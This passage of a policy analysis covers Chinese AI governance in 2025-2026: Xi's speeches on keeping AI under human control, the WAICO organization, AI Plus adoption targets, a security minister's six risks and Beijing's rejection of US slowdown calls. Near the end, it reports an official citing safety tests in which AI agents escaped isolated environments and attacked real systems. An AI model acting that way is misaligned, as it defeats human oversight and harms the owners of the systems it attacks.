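The second observation concerns safety. Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He proposed that other governments use laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same measures the Politburo listed in 2025, to prevent misuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control". The clause about control is identical in Chinese to the one in the 2023 Initiative, but the Initiative gave the task to developers, while only a state can carry out most of the measures in the speech.

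Xi ended the same observation by saying that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named nobody, but the complaint matches China's long-standing objection to American technology controls. It is odd coming from a party whose own concept of national security includes culture, food and data. It also complicates the offer for foreign governments, because Xi would consider some of the measures they regard as protection against dangerous AI to be overstretching.

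Xi mentioned Chinese modernization once in the speech, when he turned to China after the four observations. He referred to AI Plus, the programme to spread AI through the economy, and said that intelligent manufacturing had become "another shining hallmark of Chinese modernization". The Chinese word for "hallmark", 名片, literally means "business card". Like the 2022 Congress report, the speech explicitly links the doctrine to AI through industry.

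In the next sentence, Xi said in Chinese that China gives equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重). The English version of the 2023 Initiative translated this phrase almost literally. The 2026 translation reads that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which leaves out the balance between the two aims. Xi then compared AI to a fine steed that should gallop with "both speed and stability".

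Near the end, Xi said that because AI is advancing so quickly, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (失控). Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI, though he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January 2026. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. "Inherent" risks might include misaligned models, but an official essay published the day before suggested a broader worry about preserving human judgement and power.

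Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group gives more weight to the order of topics in the speech. Leaders used to address safety last, or mention it briefly alongside other topics, but in this speech it came second. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models have moved close to the frontier, so their dangers no longer look distant, and because a country that wants to lead has to address concerns that others share.

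Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese developers can publish. Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reports speculation that safety concerns might force regulators to stop open-source releases, but Xi also reaffirmed support for open source. He didn't explain how China would combine that support with its commitment to safety for the most capable models, which is hard because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

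### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Xi also presented a new institution in the speech, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries had signed its founding agreement in Shanghai the day before, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The German broadcaster DW lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, while the organization was still settling its leadership and governance.

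WAICO's declared purpose is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and to promote its "healthy and orderly development". Both phrases repeat the 2025 Politburo readout almost exactly, so wording written for party officials is now in an international agreement. The 2023 Initiative had supported discussion of an international AI institution within the UN framework, but WAICO is an independent organization. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

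Xi's accompanying promises were mostly about access to AI. China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, build application centres with six regional groupings and extend an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. He did not announce shared testing of advanced models or a procedure for reporting accidents. Schaefer sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring the Global South onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organizations, but wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

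### What Xi tells the party and what he tells foreigners

Across the four statements, Xi's language on risk became stronger with both the party and foreign governments, but in different ways. When addressing the party, he went from calling the risks "potential" to calling them "unprecedented", and from requesting analysis to listing systems to build. The phrase "always under human control" appears only in the two statements for foreign governments. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that Xi reserves this language for foreign audiences.

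Xi's speech to about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing on 8 July 2026, nine days before Shanghai, allows a partial check. The full Chinese text, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), first mentions AI as a driving force of the new technological revolution and a field for major state projects. Ethics and safety are the last of six points. Xi said there that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly apparent, a remark missing from Xinhua's main English report. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

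Xi again asked for risk assessment, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not mention human control or loss of control. He also told his listeners to publicize Chinese proposals on governing technology and to gain more influence over international rules.

That doesn't mean the concern is only for show. The phrase about human control first appeared in a domestic document, and Xi gave his January warning to the Politburo. TC260, the standards committee, had also covered loss of control in its guidance for Chinese companies by September 2025, ten months before the Shanghai speech. The strongest evidence is the list of monitoring, warning and emergency systems, because Xi gave it to officials who might have to build them, and did so more than a year before he recommended it to foreigners. There is less evidence that he worries about AI escaping human control, and it is more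 recent. According to Lu, as of July 2026 China still focused on the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

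## How the party weighs AI growth against AI risk in its plans and in the 2026 debate on slowing down

In his speeches, Xi calls for both fast growth and firm control of AI. Officials learn what that means for their work from the plans, which set targets and deadlines. In September 2026, officials also had to defend this balance in public after the heads of leading American AI companies called for slower development.

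### AI in the plans for 2026 to 2030

The Central Committee adopted its Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan at its fourth plenum, which ended on 23 October 2025. The official summary of the meeting, the *Communiqué of the Fourth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2025), lists "ensuring both development and security" last among six guiding principles for the period and keeps economic development as the party's "central task". The passages on industry, technology and national security do not mention AI, but in the passage on the armed forces the committee calls for more use of "intelligent technologies".

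The Recommendations themselves are longer and do name AI, mostly in the chapter on science and technology. There the Central Committee called for breakthroughs in theory and core technology, a better supply of computing power and data, and the full roll-out of AI Plus, so that China takes the lead in applying AI across the economy. In the next sentence, the only one there on governance, it called for better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, the same four things Xi had asked for at the Politburo session in April. Elsewhere it listed embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) among the industries of the future, and AI as a field for cooperation with Belt and Road countries.

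The chapter on national security also mentions AI, which the corresponding chapter of the 2022 Congress report did not. The Central Committee listed AI among the emerging fields where the state should build up its national security capacity, along with cyberspace, data, biology, nuclear matters, outer space, the deep sea and the polar regions. The 2024 clause on AI safety oversight, by contrast, follows food, drugs and biosafety. Inspectors can deal with bad food, but in outer space and the deep sea the state worries mostly about rivals. The new wording could therefore mean protection against AI, protection against countries with better AI, or the use of AI by China's own security services, and the Central Committee didn't specify which.

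The legislature passed the full plan in March 2026. Six months later, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited the plan's reforms of the national security system as a reason to improve AI governance more quickly.

### AI Plus and the 90 percent target

The State Council, China's cabinet, set out AI Plus in a policy document in August 2025, two months before the plenum. The plenum's Recommendations, which rank above a cabinet document, then gave the programme the party's endorsement. AI Plus has six "key actions" and eight "foundational supports", according to Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025). The actions cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

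The State Council wants the adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The plan doesn't define what these percentages measure, so a ministry might come close to the target by counting phones with an AI assistant installed. By 2035, the year when China should "basically" achieve socialist modernization, AI should have reshaped the economy and society. According to Chen, more than 500 million people in China, over a third of the population, were already using AI products by June 2026, and models were processing more than 140 trillion tokens (small units of text) a day.

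Safety is the last of the eight supports. The State Council asked for protection against opaque models, false answers and discrimination, and for the monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems that Xi had described in April. It also asked officials to assess the risk to jobs. It set no numerical targets for any of these tasks. The programme also treats AI as a tool for improving safety elsewhere, such as by preventing disasters and workplace accidents, which makes the Chinese term for "AI safety" even harder to define.

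China aims for near-universal AI adoption within five years, but some state researchers think safety is lagging behind. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, calls AI Plus a "development flywheel" and argues that industry can keep growing well only with a "safety core". CAICT also judges that defences against AI's risks are still at an exploratory stage and that testing has become harder.

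Concern about jobs may put more political pressure on the programme than any technical danger. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that fear of structural unemployment has "shot up" in two years among ordinary people, policy specialists and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The party, which puts stability first, also worries about workers' anxiety itself. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer advises Western governments to treat China as "a live, evolving experiment" because it may be the first country to face these effects on a national scale.

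### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen runs the ministry responsible for foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. In April 2026 he wrote in *Qiushi* about the plenum's principle of balancing development and security. That essay, translated as *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), treats vigilance in stable times as a major principle of party rule. On 13 September he wrote about AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. The new essay's title, reported in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), refers to both a "security barrier" for AI and its "healthy and orderly development". The essay opens by describing AI as the main battlefield of global competition in technology.

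Chen then names six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints in this order:

1. AI affects political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce rumours cheaply and stir up conflict, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. AI changes cyberattacks. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which machines find software flaws in bulk and AI fights AI.
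3. AI makes spying and leaks easier. Foreign agencies use it to collect data, and some Chinese users feed sensitive information into foreign products. Open-source agents can also let outsiders take over a device.
4. Some countries use their lead in AI to hold others back, through export controls, technical standards and closed products.
5. AI strains the way the state governs society. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, automated decisions blur responsibility, and the law falls behind.
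6. AI changes war. Chen cites its use in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, and argues that better algorithms now decide who controls the battlefield.

Political security comes first on the list, as it does in the party's wider doctrine. Most of the six risks come from an adversary, usually a foreign one, and only the fifth is mainly about AI going wrong in ordinary Chinese life. The list does not include the risk that an AI system could escape human control, although Xi had raised it in Shanghai two months earlier.

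Chen's proposed control system is broader than the list of enemies suggests. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warning. He also calls for research into where AI is heading, work on chips and basic software, and faster progress on laws covering AI from research to use. Such a platform and laws could also be used against frontier AI risk, though Chen justifies them mainly by other dangers. His proposals don't bind other ministries.

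The Cyberspace Administration, which published the essay, had given a different list twelve days earlier. At a press conference, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity bureau, named five risks (CCTV News, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). The first was technical weaknesses, such as models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The second was a jump in capability, including "extreme" loss of control. Wang pointed to recent safety tests in which AI agents escaped their isolated environments and attacked real systems. The third was agents with too much access to a user's computer. Illegal content appeared only in the fourth, along with risky biological research and lost jobs.

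Both officials count American technology controls as an AI risk, so the party line on that point seems settled. Otherwise, each starts with the dangers their own agency handles, which are hostile foreigners for the spy agency and faulty systems for the cybersecurity bureau. The order in which Chen lists the risks therefore shouldn't be read as the party's final ranking.

### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

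Chen's essay came out a day after Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It was probably not a reply, since a minister's article normally takes longer than a day to prepare. But the two texts reached foreign readers together, and Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, presented them as one story about a government that warns of AI's dangers but refuses to slow down.

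The refusal matters because of an argument common in the United States. As Thompson (2026) describes it in *How China Thinks About AI*, America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The argument depends heavily on the claim that China won't slow down, which many people who use the argument have never checked.

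*What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that Americans had made similar proposals in June and July without provoking an official Chinese response. Amodei's proposal differed by combining a slowdown with measures against China. He argued that the United States could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian states allowed. He wanted to protect that lead with tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on "distillation", the practice of training one company's model on another's output.

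Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded on 14 September by calling the American discussion "fear-mongering" that "will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also quotes the commerce ministry, which saw the essay as further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony". The phrase "Cold War script" came from the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, which interviewed three Chinese specialists. One of them, Xiang Ligang, argued that Amodei contradicts himself by wanting to hold China back now and cooperate with it later. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

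Two days later the same newspaper dismissed Amodei's American opponents as well. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), Qi quotes experts who think both camps in Washington want to contain China. The experts had some evidence for this, since the Speaker of the House had just rejected a moratorium, arguing that it would make America lose its edge over China.

Sheehan and Zhuang stress that these replies hardly dealt with slowing down and were overwhelmingly about how Amodei wrote about China. The party reliably answers an attack on itself before it considers anything else in the same text. Outside the official statements, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, much as many Americans did. In private conversations, some influential policy specialists expressed growing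 concern about frontier risks and interest in pacing as one possible response. These conversations are weaker evidence than published texts because nobody else can check them, but an adviser interested in Amodei's idea that month would have had good reason not to say so in print.

### Why slowing down can look dangerous to the party

The official hostility draws on an older party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Applied to AI, the argument is fairly coherent. If American companies have the most capable hacking models, China needs comparable ones to find the flaws in its own networks first. If Washington can cut off advanced chips, every year without domestic ones leaves China open to pressure. Slower growth would also weaken the economy, on which the party's authority partly rests. Chen's second and fourth risks fit this argument closely, and he calls for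 both progress on chips and stricter control in the same essay.

The argument works well against a plan under which China alone slows down, or under which both countries stop while the United States is ahead and keeps its chip controls. It is weaker against a slowdown that both countries could verify and that left neither further behind. It fails against a danger that comes from the technology itself, because if a more capable model is harder to control, building it sooner does not protect China from it.

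Official writers usually deny that speed and safety conflict. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), published in July by Xinhua, the state news agency, says that trustworthy AI is not meant to put "shackles" on development. Following Xi's image of AI as a fine horse, it argues that running fast and running steadily support each other. That is true for many everyday problems, because customers avoid products that fail, but it doesn't help a regulator deal with a powerful model that would sell well and might be dangerous.

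By December, *People's Daily* was printing a more demanding version. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, calls safety an important precondition for high-quality development. Zhang counts systems escaping control among the risks and wants safety requirements to apply to a model from its first data to its retirement. Under Zhang's proposals, high-risk systems would keep records for auditors and have a human ready to take over, risky uses would need official permission where the law provides for it, and low-risk uses would face lighter rules. The newspaper's editors evidently found this acceptable, but Zhang runs a provincial research institute and signed the article personally, so it carries much less weight than an editorial or a minister's essay.

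### Scientists and scholars who go further

Chinese specialists can publish warnings more alarming than anything in the party's plans. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has argued for caution on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) since at least 2023. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction, and that nobody has yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect humanity. Zeng also leads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance and has advised the UN, so officials can easily hear his views. But his views aren't the government's position, and no party plan adopts his reasoning.

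Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, writes about an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Weng uses the nuclear accident as a metaphor for the kind of disaster that safety rules should be built around. Weng argues that existing research follows a risk only from process to result, and pays too little attention to who creates the risk beforehand and how the damage affects later generations.

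Weng would add both and proposes three standards. Transparency would let investigators trace an accident back to those responsible. Prevention would require safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems that keep working when a part fails. The third standard is meant to stop harm from being passed on and covers energy use, "ethical debt" and the breakdown of social ties. Weng starts from the image of a sudden catastrophe, but this third standard is mostly about slower damage.

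A student wrote the paper, so it does not commit the school or the leadership to any position, even though the school's name makes it sound more official. State research funds for a project on national security law supported the paper, which suggests that the subject is respectable inside the party.

### Two explanations of the balance

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that policy has moved in cycles since 2017. In their account, China's leaders feel able to tighten control when they think the country's technology and economy are strong, and loosen it when they think China is behind or growth is weak. For example, the Cyberspace Administration published strict draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had shown how far behind Chinese companies were, and softened them considerably by July.

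In 2026 the two conditions, China's position in AI and the state of its economy, point in opposite directions. *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*, a digest of a commentary on the plan, describes a country going from "follower" to "frontrunner" in AI. It also lists weak demand, an ageing population and unresolved risks in property and local debt. On Singer and Sheehan's account, the first condition should lead to tighter control and the second to looser control. Officials now talk about risk more forcefully, but the adoption targets stand and no comprehensive AI law has passed. This mix fits the account, but so would several other outcomes. A better test will come if Chinese models fall well behind again, because the account predicts that regulators would then loosen control.

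The rival explanation is that the party always puts keeping control first. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, a French translation of Chen's essay with commentary, argues that the party worries mainly about what AI could do to its hold on politics. The order of Chen's list supports this, and so do the 2023 rules, since the regulator kept the requirement that AI output uphold "core socialist values" even when it softened them. Halter's explanation accounts less well for the timing, because a constant aim can't explain why other requirements were strict in April and milder in July.

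Wang's list also counts against this explanation. A model that breaks out of its test environment is a problem for any government, and the Cyberspace Administration ranked that danger above illegal content. Arguing that the party fears such a model because the party controls everything else would make the explanation impossible to disprove.

On the evidence so far, the party's wish for political control explains which rules never loosen, and Singer and Sheehan's cycle explains much of what happens to the other rules. Neither fully explains the new attention in 2026 to loss of control over AI. Wang's explanation was simpler: several large technology companies had just reported models getting out of hand.
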